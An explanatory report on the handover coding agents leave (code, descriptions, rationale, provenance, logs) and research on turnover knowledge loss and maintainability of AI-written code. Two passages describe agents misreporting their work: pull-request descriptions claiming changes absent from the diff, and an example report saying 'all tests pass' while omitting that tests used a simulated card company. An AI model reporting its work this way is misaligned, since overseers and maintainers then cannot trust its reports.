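# What coding agents should leave behind so humans can maintain and audit their work

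## What does a coding agent hand over, and who needs it?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files, runs commands and delivers changes to software with little step-by-step direction. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Given a request such as "fix the failing tests", the agent looks for the relevant files, edits them and tries out the result. Its handover is everything it leaves for whoever deals with the software next. Besides code, this includes tests, explanations, reasons and records, any of which can be poor or missing.

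Agents now write a large share of new software. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, more than 40% of the changes that people and agents proposed in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which reports these company figures, puts the September number at 110 million. These figures don't measure quality. The software company JetBrains surveyed over 15,000 professional developers between May and July, and its *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that the average respondent attributed about 47% of the previous month's work code entirely to agents. The 47% is rough because developers made their own estimates in broad bands, and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%.

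### Repositories, commits and pull requests

A software project is usually kept in a repository, a folder of files with the history of every change to them. A program called Git records that history. Programmers and agents save their work in commits, each a set of changes to one or more files. According to GitHub's *Commits*, every commit has a unique ID that identifies the changes, when they were made and who made them, and its author must add a short message describing the commit.

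A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, with a description, that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the project. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, it contains the description and discussion, the commits, the results of automatic checks, and the "diff", which shows the lines added and removed. Review is optional in many projects, and most agent-written pull requests get no review, as Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues note in *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026).

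### What remains when a session ends

An agent works in a loop and uses the output of each step to choose the next. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. Asked to fix failing tests, Claude Code might run the tests, read the errors, search for the source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

One run of this kind is a session, and its step-by-step record is the session log, which research papers call a trajectory. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a dataset of cloud-based agents working on GitHub. Its logs contain the user's request, the agent's reasoning text, and every tool call with its inputs and result. A tool call is a single action, such as opening a file or running a command.

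During a session, what the agent has read and concluded is in its context window, the text that the underlying model can take into account at one time. The model does not learn from the session, and a new session starts with none of the earlier conversation. Some details can be lost before the session ends, because Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary when the window fills. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from the beginning may disappear.

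A colleague can ask a human programmer why they wrote something, even if the programmer has forgotten some of the details. With an agent, the context behind a choice is gone unless someone saved it. juri.dev's *Your agent sessions are more important than your Git history* compares the end of each session to a fully informed co-worker leaving the company. Its author works on a product that captures sessions and so has a stake in the argument, but the comparison fits Anthropic's account of how sessions work. Claude Code can, however, save notes for later sessions, and a user can reopen an old session as long as its log still exists.

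### An example: the payment service

Suppose an online shop finds that its payment service sometimes charges a customer twice for one order, and an engineer asks a coding agent to fix the problem. The agent reads the code and finds the cause. The connection sometimes drops after the service has charged the card but before the shop's app receives the confirmation. The app then sends the payment again, and the service treats it as a new payment.

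The agent first tries a database lock. A lock lets only one process at a time work on an order, so a second process has to wait and can then detect that the first has already charged the card. In a trial with many simultaneous payments, the service stalls because each lock ties up a database connection until the card company replies, which can take thirty seconds.

So the agent rejects the lock and adds a unique request key. The app now generates a random key for each purchase and sends it with every retry. The service stores the key before it charges the card. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the earlier result without charging the card again.

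The last detail is how long to keep the keys. The engineer mentions during the session that the mobile app keeps resending failed payments for up to 24 hours, and the agent sets the period to 48 hours. All the tests pass, but they ran only against a simulated card company.

### The layers of a handover

The first layer is the code and its tests, which show what the software does. A reader can find the table of keys, the check against it and the 48-hour setting, and can see that a repeated payment produces one charge. The code and tests don't explain why the setting is 48 hours, and they don't include the lock, which the agent deleted. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026) separates questions about how software works from questions about why it was built that way, using a constructed example in which an agent changes how a system resends failed messages.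 A map of the current repository is enough to explain how delivery works from end to end. To find out why the system lengthens the delay between attempts and does not use a queue, someone has to go back to the sessions in which the engineer and the agent made those decisions.

The change description comes next. It consists of the commit messages and the pull request text. It is short and sits beside the change, so a reviewer will probably read it first. It is also the agent's own account of its work. Estes and colleagues cite an analysis of 23,247 agent-written pull requests in which the most common mismatch was a description of work absent from the diff. A reader cannot detect this mismatch from the description alone.

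Documentation includes guides, code comments and files of standing instructions for agents. A developer of the shop's app could learn from it that every repeat must carry the original key. Documentation stays accurate only while someone updates it, and a rule can remain after its purpose is lost. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) studied the instruction files that agents read at the start of their work and found a pattern of growth consistent with instructions outlasting the reasons for them. If that explanation is right, maintainers end up with rules they cannot safely delete.

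A design rationale consists of the reasons for a design choice, including constraints, assumptions and rejected alternatives. Teams often put it in a decision record, a short, dated document that describes one choice, its context and its consequences. For the payment service, the rationale would cover the stalled lock and the 24 hours of resending. The app may have changed since then, so a reader still has to check whether those reasons hold.

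A provenance record links a piece of code to the person, model and session that produced it. A simple one is a line in the commit that names the agent as co-author. Claude Code can add this line, and users can turn it off. A fuller record lets an investigator find the session behind the code and the person who started it, but it does not measure the code's quality.

The work report is the agent's written account of what it did and what it established. In the payment case, it might read "Duplicate charges fixed, all tests pass." The engineer and their manager would probably both take that to mean more than it does, because the report doesn't mention that the card company was simulated. To check the report, a reader needs the code, the test results or the log.

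The session log is the last and largest item. It includes the failed lock, the engineer's remark about the mobile app and the commands that ran the tests, but it can't fully answer a reviewer's questions. Estes and colleagues rated how far a log could supply eleven things that reviewers want to know about a change. They rated only provenance as directly answerable, and specialised expertise, such as who on the team knows this part of the system, as not answerable at all. They rated the rest, including rationale, alternatives and evidence of testing, as partly answerable. For instance, a log may contain a passing test, but the reviewer must still judge whether that test exercised the change. They based these ratings on their reading of earlier studies and have not yet tried the idea with working reviewers.

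Logs are also long, and many lack the agent's reasoning. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their logs. The sessions contain 2 million tool calls, or roughly 110 each. Only about 6,600 include reasoning text. In the others, a reader can see what the agent did and what it told the user, but has to infer why.

### Three recipients

A maintainer is a person who must later repair, change or extend the software. Suppose the shop kept only the code and tests. A year later, the table of keys has grown large and slow, and a new maintainer opens the payment service to see what she can remove. She finds the 48-hour setting with no explanation. Git's "blame" command, which shows who last changed each line, gives her the name of the engineer, who did not write the line and no longer remembers the session. The session log is gone too. According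 to Anthropic, Claude Code by default deletes the logs on a user's computer after 30 days, except those from sessions in its desktop app.

She cuts the setting to one hour. The tests all pass, because they repeat a payment after only one second. Then a customer's phone loses its signal just after a payment. When it reconnects that evening, the app resends the payment and the shop charges the customer twice. She could also have thought the table of keys too elaborate and replaced it with a database lock, which would have worked until the first busy day. A competent person with only the code to go on could reasonably make either mistake, and two sentences of rationale would have prevented both.

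An auditor, unlike a maintainer, has to establish afterwards what happened, which person or system did it, on whose authority and with what checks. If the shop's bank asks about the double charges, the auditor has to find out who approved the one-hour setting and whether anyone tested the keys against the real card company. A well-written explanation is of limited use because it may be wrong or may have been written later. The auditor wants the original commands and outputs, most of which the maintainer would rather not read. Keeping them also creates a security risk. Claude Code stores its logs as unencrypted text, including any password that a command prints.

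The third recipient is the next agent, which resumes the work in a new session or after a summary has replaced the old conversation. It can read a repository far faster than a person can, but it has only what someone wrote down. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), an agent settled on a plan partway through a session, and the experimenters condensed the session's history in several ways before letting the agent continue. When the condensed version kept the agent's own prose word for word, the agent still had its plan when it reached the relevant code in 48% to 70% of runs, depending on the version. When a digest or summary replaced the prose, the figure was 23% to 33%. With one kind of digest, the agent could see that it had read a certain file but not what it had concluded from it.

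Without the explicit statement of the decision, the agent still kept its direction in 40 of 70 runs, because the sentences and actions that followed revealed the decision. This is one case, and the percentages may not carry over to other tasks. But it suggests that a list of files read and changed is a poor handover, even for a reader that can reopen every file on the list.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes that an agent maintaining research records over many sessions end each session by writing a few lines on what it decided and why, then read them at the start of the next. For the payment service, the agent could write just that the lock stalled under load and that keys must last longer than the 24 hours the app spends resending.

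## What is lost when the author of a program leaves?

Software teams had this problem long before coding agents, because programmers change jobs and other people have to repair what they wrote. The computer scientist Peter Naur gave an influential account of what is lost in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the most important thing programmers produce is their own understanding of how the program deals with the problem, which he called a theory. He considered the program text and documentation secondary, and thought they could never contain all of the theory.

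### Naur's argument

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each piece of code corresponds to in the outside world and why the code is the way it is. The programmer can also see how best to fit in a new demand, which depends on noticing that it resembles something the program already does. Naur held that nobody can write down criteria for such resemblances, just as nobody can for the resemblance between two faces or two tunes, so no document can contain the theory.

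His main evidence was a compiler that group A had written and group B had to extend to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design and personal advice from group A. Yet in several major cases, group B proposed patches that did not use facilities the documentation discussed at length, and that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

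Naur's other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked with it since its design. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly got stuck on problems that the first group cleared up easily.

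If Naur is right, passing tests are weak evidence that a change is good. Someone could replace the payment service's request key with a database lock and still see every test pass. Naur also argued that a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. The death becomes apparent when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. In his view, new programmers can take over a theory only by working closely with people who already have it. He called revival from documentation alone "strictly impossible" and advised a team in that position to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

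The two cases come from Naur's own experience or from people he knew, and neither has a comparison group. They show only that particular documents were not enough for particular readers. The general argument also doesn't prove that reviving a theory from documents is "impossible". Even if nobody can write a theory down completely, a reader who knows something about payments and mobile phones may build one that isn't an exact copy but is good enough to change the payment service safely. Naur partly concedes this in the same paragraph, where he says that revival is at best costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original.

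### Projects that lost their core developers

Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and copy, offer a rough test of what happens when a program's authors leave. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub. In 315 of them, or 16%, all the core developers had left at some point. The core was defined as the smallest group of people on whom the project depended, and a developer counted as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one. Of the 315 projects, 128 recovered because new developers, usually just one, joined the core. In 48% of the recoveries, the new core developers included someone who had never contributed before the old core left.

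This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of Naur's claim but easier to reconcile with the weak form, because "recovered" means only that someone became a main author of the code. Naur's compiler would have counted as a survivor even after ten years of clumsy additions. Many newcomers also had people to ask. Avelino and colleagues surveyed the new core developers about what had helped them and received 33 replies. The most common answer, given by 12, was friendly and active owners or members of the project. Only two named clean, well-designed code. About half had taken on the work because they were using the software themselves.

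Smaller projects do worse. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects, many of them only modestly popular, and found that 89% had lost all their core developers at least once. Only 27% of these attracted a new core developer. Lost knowledge probably explains only part of that. A project can also end because nobody needs it any more, or because nobody has the time to work on it. Lack of time was the barrier that the 2019 respondents named most often.

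### Abandoned files

In a company, a manager can assign someone to take over a departed author's code, so it matters how much code loses its author and who takes it over. *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (Rigby, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) studied Google's Chrome browser and a project at the telecommunications company Avaya. The researchers used Git's "blame" information, or its equivalent, to find who had last changed each line. They counted a file as abandoned once people who had left were the last to change at least 90% of its lines.

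At Avaya, an average of 209 files became abandoned each quarter, but the losses were very uneven. Rigby and colleagues used a measure from finance to estimate the average loss in the worst 5% of quarters. It came to 797 files, 3.8 times the overall average, so a team that plans for a typical quarter will be badly prepared for a bad one. The estimate rests on only eight quarters of data, but Nassif and Robillard, in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, found the same pattern in eight open-source projects, where the worst-case figure ranged from 1.9 to 11.4 times the average.

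Experienced developers took over most of the abandoned files. Wilson (2021), in a review also titled *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, quotes figures showing that 81% of the developers who adopted a file at Avaya had at least a year's experience, as did 54% at Chrome. Newcomers in their first quarter adopted only 16% of the files. Rigby and colleagues also tried to predict the successor from records of who had worked on which files. They were right 48% of the time at Avaya and 34% at Chrome, and estimated that having successors could cut the expected loss by up to 15%.

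In seven of the eight projects Nassif and Robillard studied, at least a quarter of the abandoned files went without a successor for two years or more, and in five projects more than half did. Some of these files may work and need no attention, but the measure can't distinguish them from files that everyone is afraid to touch. It also misses reviewers who know the code well but haven't edited it.

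Evidence on the harm this causes is less direct. The abstract of the 2016 study, which Wilson reproduces, refers to earlier research in which people who maintained abandoned code were less productive and more likely to make mistakes. Nourry and colleagues cite a study by Ferreira, Silva and Valente of 174 open-source projects, in which projects with higher turnover tended to fix bugs more slowly. That is a correlation, and developers may also leave because a project is in trouble.

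### The truck factor

The truck factor, or bus factor, is the smallest number of people who would have to leave a team (or be hit by a truck, hence the name) before its project is in serious trouble. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used way to calculate it from a project's version history.

Their method starts by deciding who knows each file. Every developer who has changed the file gets a degree-of-authorship score:

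score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number that everyone else has made. Suppose Ana created a file and has changed it five times, and Ben has changed it twice. Ana scores about 4.86 and Ben about 3.05. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the file's highest score. Ben misses both thresholds, so Ana is the file's only author.

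The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files and checks how many files still have an author. It repeats this until fewer than half of the files have one. The truck factor is the number of developers it has removed.

In a project with ten files, Ana knows four, Ben knows three others and Cho knows the remaining three. If Ana leaves, someone still knows six of the files, which is more than half. If Ben leaves too, only Cho's three are still known, so the truck factor is two. If an agent had instead written six of the ten files and no person understood them, people would know only four files, which is under half, so the truck factor would be zero before anybody left.

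Low truck factors are normal even without agents. Avelino and colleagues calculated the truck factor of 133 popular GitHub projects and got one or two for 65% of them. The Linux kernel had the highest, 57. They then asked the projects' developers whether losing the people counted in the truck factor would cause trouble. The answer was yes for 24 projects, partly for six, and no for 27. Those who said no mostly thought that others could take over. The truck factor is therefore better at showing where knowledge is concentrated than at predicting whether a project would collapse.

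The calculation works only if the people in the version history understand what they committed. If Ana, Ben and Cho had each committed some of the agent's files under their own names, it could still return two. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that this ruins every measure of knowledge based on authorship, and that adjusting the scores cannot fix them. A person who studied the agent's code before merging it and a person who never opened it leave the same record in the version history. Wheeler has no new data, and the claim that authorship is no longer evidence of understanding seems too strong. People who merge code may still know more about it, on average, than colleagues who didn't, but researchers would have to measure how much more.

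In *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, Cury and Avelino (2025) tested how easily generated code could change developers' expertise scores. They collected source files that linked to ChatGPT conversations and measured how much of the generated code the developers had copied exactly. They then removed a corresponding share of lines from developers' scores in 24 well-known projects. Most of their scenarios had a measurable effect. But Cury and Avelino assumed that people learn less from copied code, so the result shows that the metric is fragile and doesn't show that anyone understood less.

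### How much does documentation help?

Developers asked in a 2016 survey by Avelino and colleagues what would soften the loss of a key colleague mentioned documentation most often. It came up in 36 answers, compared with 15 for an active community and 10 each for automatic tests and readable code. One of the surveyed projects, Homebrew-Cask, had already lost its main author and was doing fine. A developer on the project credited comprehensive documentation and colleagues willing to teach newcomers the rules.

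Developers who had taken over a project gave different answers. In the 2019 survey, documentation is not among the categories of things that helped, although some respondents may have meant it when they mentioned well-known engineering principles. The sample is small and leaves out everyone who tried to take over a badly documented project and gave up. Still, these answers are a reason to be careful with the earlier result, which mostly records what people expected to need.

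In *Mitigating the Impact of Member Turnover in Information Systems Development Projects*, Pee, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2014) compared ways to limit the damage when people leave company projects. According to Nassif and Robillard, they found two of them useful: planning who will succeed whom, and keeping a shared store of knowledge.

Naur's fault-finding programmers wanted only the annotated code, while the site programmers had more documentation but got less from it because they knew less about the program. A document that is clear to the author's colleagues may be of little use to a stranger, and the author will have trouble noticing this. Documentation can also become wrong when nobody updates it. Any edit to the code can make a description of what it does wrong, while the reason for the code becomes wrong when circumstances change, for example when the mobile app stops resending payments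 for 24 hours.

All of this evidence comes from experience and opinion. The two surveys did not test whether documentation led to better changes, or how quickly it went out of date. The author's memory is also an imperfect standard to compare documentation with, because it changes over time. One developer told Avelino and colleagues that programmers who return to their own very old code have to read it almost as newcomers.

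### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Since early 2026, much of the discussion of lost understanding has described it as debt. Programmers have long used "technical debt" to mean the extra work that messy code and hurried shortcuts create later. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) adds two kinds. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software. Intent debt is the absence or loss of the written goals, constraints and reasons that people and agents need to change the software safely.

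Storey, a software-engineering researcher, describes a student team in an entrepreneurship course whose progress had stalled by week eight because simple changes broke things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey talked with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to fit together. They hadn't written the reasons down either.

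In the payment service, the large, slow table of keys is technical debt. The team has cognitive debt because nobody on it can predict what a shorter setting will do, and intent debt because it has no note that the app keeps resending for 24 hours. A team can have cognitive and intent debt even if the code is excellent.

Cognitive debt is close to what Naur described, and Storey cites him for it but gives writing a larger role than he did. Without a record of goals and reasons, a team can't repair its understanding, and an agent has no reliable source of guidance. Reasons are also easiest to capture when someone makes the decision, whereas a team can clean up messy code later. Both points support keeping decision records. But Storey is wary of letting AI write all the explanations, because a team may then have a full set of documents that no member has had to think about, which makes the gap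 in their understanding harder to see.

Storey reports that some practitioners think recording intent isn't worth the effort, because a team can reconstruct what it needs when it needs it. That is plausible for facts that leave a trace in the code, but much less so for the 24 hours, which the engineer mentioned once in a session. Others doubt that people need this understanding at all, because managers have always had to trust their teams. They may be right about the inner workings of a small, replaceable component.

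Very little of this is backed by numbers. The student team is a single case without a comparison. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, articles and similar sources in which practitioners describe the problem. The practitioners report harder maintenance and debugging, and knowledge scattered across the team. The review doesn't estimate how common these problems are, and many of the accounts respond to an earlier post by Storey, so they aren't fully independent. The review does offer a useful working definition of cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its work requires. Under this definition, not knowing how something works becomes a problem only when someone needs that knowledge for the work.

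Researchers have measured individuals more than teams. In a much-cited study, Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest neural connectivity and felt the least ownership of their text. But writing an essay is very different from working on a shared codebase. Researchers have begun to test how well people understand agent-written code, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that few studies examine missing comprehension of actual software. According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. In *Cognitive Tours*, Storey (2026) presents a prototype that leads a reader through linked user needs, design decisions, code and tests, but does not test whether it improves readers' understanding.

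There is also no agreed way to measure a team's debt. Storey suggests tracking how long newcomers take to become useful and how concentrated knowledge is. The usual measures of concentration are the authorship scores that Wheeler rejects. Wheeler would instead assess whether people can predict how the system will behave, find where a change belongs, and work out the reason for a design choice. Researchers have tested such abilities in individuals, using fragments of code, but according to Wheeler nobody has a way to measure them continuously for a whole system and team.

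### A departed colleague and an ended session

To a maintainer, an ended agent session looks much like a colleague who has left, but people leave in different ways. For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies about departures. DX's newsletter summary, *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, notes that the truck factor assumes the worst case, in which someone leaves suddenly and completely. The end of an agent session is often predictable, so the agent can write its handover beforehand. It may also be temporary, because the user can sometimes reopen the session.

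The larger difference is that a team can log everything a coding agent reads, tries and types in a session, and no employer has such a record for a departed programmer. If the payment service's log had survived, the maintainer could have searched it for the reason behind the 48 hours.

Naur would have answered that a log is one more document. It records what came up during the work, but a maintainer a year later will have other questions. A reason will be missing if the agent never put it into words or if the log omits the agent's reasoning, as most logs in *SWE-chat* do. A new agent can answer questions about the log, but it is interpreting the record and may be wrong about why the earlier agent did something.

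It is also debatable whether an agent has a theory to lose. Naur argued that only people could have one, because nobody can reduce it to rules. That argument doesn't settle the case for today's language models, which learn from examples and don't work from a written list of criteria. Ryle's more practical test is whether the agent can explain the program, justify it and adapt it well, which someone could check while the session is still open. A departing programmer takes away both general skill and knowledge of the particular program, whereas the next session with the same model has the same skill and lacks only that knowledge.

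An agent's departure is worse in another respect. When a programmer left Avaya, most of the people who took over the files had at least a year's experience. An agent may have worked alone, and it leaves at the end of every session, perhaps several times a day. The only person likely to know anything about the work is the one who gave the instructions. For the payment service, that person is the engineer, who has forgotten the session.

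## Can others understand and change code that an agent wrote?

Studies of how well people understand and change code written with AI seem to contradict each other. Students who built a program with an agent understood it less well than students who wrote their own. Yet professional developers who had to change AI-assisted code they hadn't written did about as well as others did with code written without AI.

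### Understanding one's own program

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game based on tic-tac-toe. Half of the students, chosen at random, worked with an agent that edited their files, showed them each edit and summarised what it had done. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of a few lines, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets.

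After at most 50 minutes, the students answered twelve questions about their own code, of which they could see only short extracts in the questions. Nobody had told them to expect questions. A language model tailored the questions to each student's program, and the researchers checked samples for errors and for differences in difficulty between the groups.

The groups differed most in recognizing their own code. Students saw two snippets that did the same thing and had to pick the one from their own program. Chatbot users were right 96% of the time and agent users 59%, where guessing would give 50%. Agent users were also worse at picking out the names of functions and page elements in their code (70% against 79%) and at saying what a piece of it was for (63% against 86%). Students also had to predict what would happen to the game if someone changed a particular piece of code, and on this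 the groups scored about the same (74% and 75%). Averaged over all four types of question, agent users scored about 67% and chatbot users about 84%.

The similar scores on the prediction questions matter because predicting the effect of a change is close to what a maintainer does. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the game behaved but not its code. Recognising a snippet is largely a test of memory, and people remember what they have typed. The gap in explaining what code was for is harder to attribute to memory, because students could see the code.

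The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot, including those who had used the agent before. The former agent users met about 4 percentage points more of the requirements than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 16 points worse to 24 points better.

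They had also started from better code, because the agent had completed more of the original game. Once the researchers controlled for the accuracy of this first version, the order reversed and the agent users did worse. In a further analysis, the better starting code was associated with a gain of about 18 points and the lower comprehension with a loss of about 20, so the two nearly cancelled out. These two estimates are less reliable than the comparison between the groups, because researchers can't randomly assign students a level of comprehension, and able students may both understand more and extend code better. The analysis adjusted for scores on a short background quiz, but the quiz is only a rough measure of ability.

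Some habits were associated with low understanding. About 79% of the prompts to the agent were requirements copied from the task description. Students who copied requirements averaged 65% on the questions, compared with 74% for those who turned them into technical instructions, for example by naming the page element to change. The six students who let the agent's edits through by typing the next prompt averaged 62%. The seven who accepted edits file by file averaged 78%, which was still below the average for chatbot users. These careful students also had stronger backgrounds, but the pattern remained when the researchers accounted for that.

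Students who asked the agent to explain the code didn't understand it better. The six who asked averaged 64%, perhaps because they were already confused. Students whose main file was shorter and had a smaller share of comments scored higher. The groups are small and overlap, and Balepur and colleagues call all of these comparisons exploratory.

Agent users knew that they understood less but still preferred the agent. They rated their understanding lower than chatbot users rated theirs, and across both groups, students who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher.

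The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that is far weaker than today's. A newer model would probably write a more accurate first version, which would help with the extension. It's less clear that comprehension would improve, since students would have even less reason to look at the code. The study also covers only students and one small program. Professionals who expect to maintain what they build may read the code more carefully.

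Understanding a particular program is different from learning to program. Balepur and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin and earlier work by Kazemitabaar and others as evidence that AI tools built to finish tasks make it harder for people to learn new skills. In both groups, students with better background scores understood their code better, so people who learn less while using agents may later understand less of the code agents write for them.

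### Taking over a stranger's code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) instead tested developers who had to change code someone else had written. They recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, and published their plan before collecting data. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, with or without an AI assistant. In the second phase, 75 new developers were each randomly assigned one of the finished solutions and had to extend it without AI. Forty worked on code written with AI assistance and 35 on code written without it.

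The researchers found no significant difference on any of their four measures. The median time was 136 minutes on AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on the other code. Automatic tests covered about 70% of the code in both groups. The developers rated their own productivity at 3.95 and 4.06 out of 5. Code quality was 8.49 and 8.44 on CodeHealth, a ten-point scale that deducts points for patterns known to make code hard to follow. CodeHealth was developed by CodeScene, the first author's employer. A second statistical analysis showed a small advantage in CodeHealth, of 0.1 points, when the original developer was a habitual AI user.

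Developers who inherited AI-assisted code more often made an already complicated method worse (55% against 31%), typically by adding another branch to the search function. They also removed complicated methods more often (20% against 9%). Developers who inherited code written without AI more often ended up passing long lists of simple values between methods. These differences roughly balanced out in the overall score.

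Borg and colleagues found no significant difference, but their study could have missed a small one. They wanted 128 people in the second phase and got 75, which gave them a good chance of detecting a large effect but only a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The confidence interval for the time difference runs from 90 minutes faster on AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. The times are also imprecise, because about half of all participants took breaks and many of them had to estimate how long they had worked.

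Dropouts are another problem. Of the 225 developers assigned to the second phase, only 75 submitted a solution that passed the tests. Many participants in such a study never start, for reasons unrelated to the code, but the results would also leave out anyone who gave up because the inherited code was too confusing.

The experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025, and the AI users mostly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and the editor Cursor. Nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent, though one participant let a tool called Cline do most of the work and guided it. That solution added 3,094 lines and had the best CodeHealth score of the first phase, but none of the second-phase developers completed the follow-up task on it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about code that a professional wrote with an assistant of that time, but provides little evidence about code that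 an agent wrote largely alone.

### Agents that build on agent-written code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied code that agents wrote alone, but the successors who worked on that code were also agents. Its method, CodeThread, starts from existing benchmarks of real software problems. Each problem comes with the project's code, a description of a bug or missing feature, and tests that check whether a solution works.

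The researchers first emptied the functions involved in the original problem, leaving only their names and inputs, and had an agent rewrite them. The rewritten functions had to pass all the tests of existing behaviour without already solving the original problem. This produced two versions of the project, one with the human developers' functions and one with the agent's. The same agent then tried to solve the original problem on each version. Because the task and its tests were the same, a difference in success should come from the starting code.

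Patel and colleagues ran this experiment with four models on benchmarks that cover bug fixes (SWE-Bench Verified and Multilingual), longer changes across several files (SWE-Bench Pro) and new features (FeatBench). The table gives the percentage of follow-on tasks solved, first on human code and then on agent code.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
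| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7 → 66.7 | 62.6 → 61.6 | 65.7 → 62.6 | 74.7 → 68.7 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 53.1 → 50.0 | 46.9 → 50.0 | 62.5 → 59.4 | 65.6 → 62.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 46.3 → 38.6 | 39.0 → 39.8 | 45.2 → 32.0 | 43.6 → 36.7 |
| FeatBench | 50.0 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 43.8 | 62.5 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 56.2 |

Success rates were lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop, 13.1 points, was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5 did slightly better on agent code in two benchmarks. On FeatBench, Claude did better on agent code and MiniMax did equally well. But FeatBench contributed only 16 tasks, so Claude's 6.2-point gain there reflects one task and GPT-5's 12.5-point loss reflects two.

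In total, across the 406 tasks in the comparison, GLM solved 39 fewer on agent code than on human code, Claude and MiniMax each solved 25 fewer, and GPT-5 solved the same number on both. Each model built on code it had written itself, so GPT-5 may have written code that was easier to build on, or it may have been better at working with the code it was given. The average drop was 8.2 points for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), the largest of any task type, and about 4 points for bug fixes, the smallest.

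Patel and colleagues tested whether this happens because agents write more complicated code. In the cases where an agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other, they compared the length of the code and standard measures of its complexity, such as the number of separate paths through a function and the depth of nested conditions. For the code that the agent had inherited, none of these measures predicted which version the agent would fail on.

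A change in how the code handled bad input and errors did help to predict failure. When an agent's rewrite handled them differently from the human version, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high as when it didn't. For example, the original payment code might stop with an error if a request has no key, while an agent's rewrite treats the missing key as blank and continues. Both versions could pass the existing tests and look equally simple. If another agent then adds a feature that relies on the error, the feature will work on the original but fail on the rewrite. A complexity score can't reveal this problem because it measures the code's structure, not which behavior other code relies on.

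This explains only part of the gap. In about a fifth of the failures that the researchers traced with a language model's help, the changed error handling was directly connected to the failed test. They couldn't identify the cause of most of the others. On agent code, larger edits in the follow-on task were also associated with failure, but they may be a symptom of the trouble rather than its cause.

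The design may also favour the human code somewhat. The project's developers wrote the tests for the follow-on task to fit their own program, so a rewrite that reports a different but reasonable error can fail them. In a real project, that difference would often be a fault, because other parts of the software may depend on the old behaviour. Each model also attempted each task only once per version, so some of the differences in results are noise. Agent code still seems to have often been a worse base for these agents, but the size of the disadvantage varied and it did not affect every model.

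Cleaner code may also reduce the work an agent does to make a change, even when it doesn't make the change more likely to succeed. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents on cleaner and messier versions of the same code, using six matched pairs and 33 tasks. The agents were just as likely to finish on either version, but on the cleaner one they went back to files they had already edited about a third less often.

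### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Balepur and colleagues tested participants on programs the participants had built themselves, while Borg and colleagues tested participants on programs they had never seen. Someone new to a program starts with no knowledge of its code, whether or not an AI helped write it. An agent can therefore leave its user with a poor understanding of the program without making the code harder for the next person to read.

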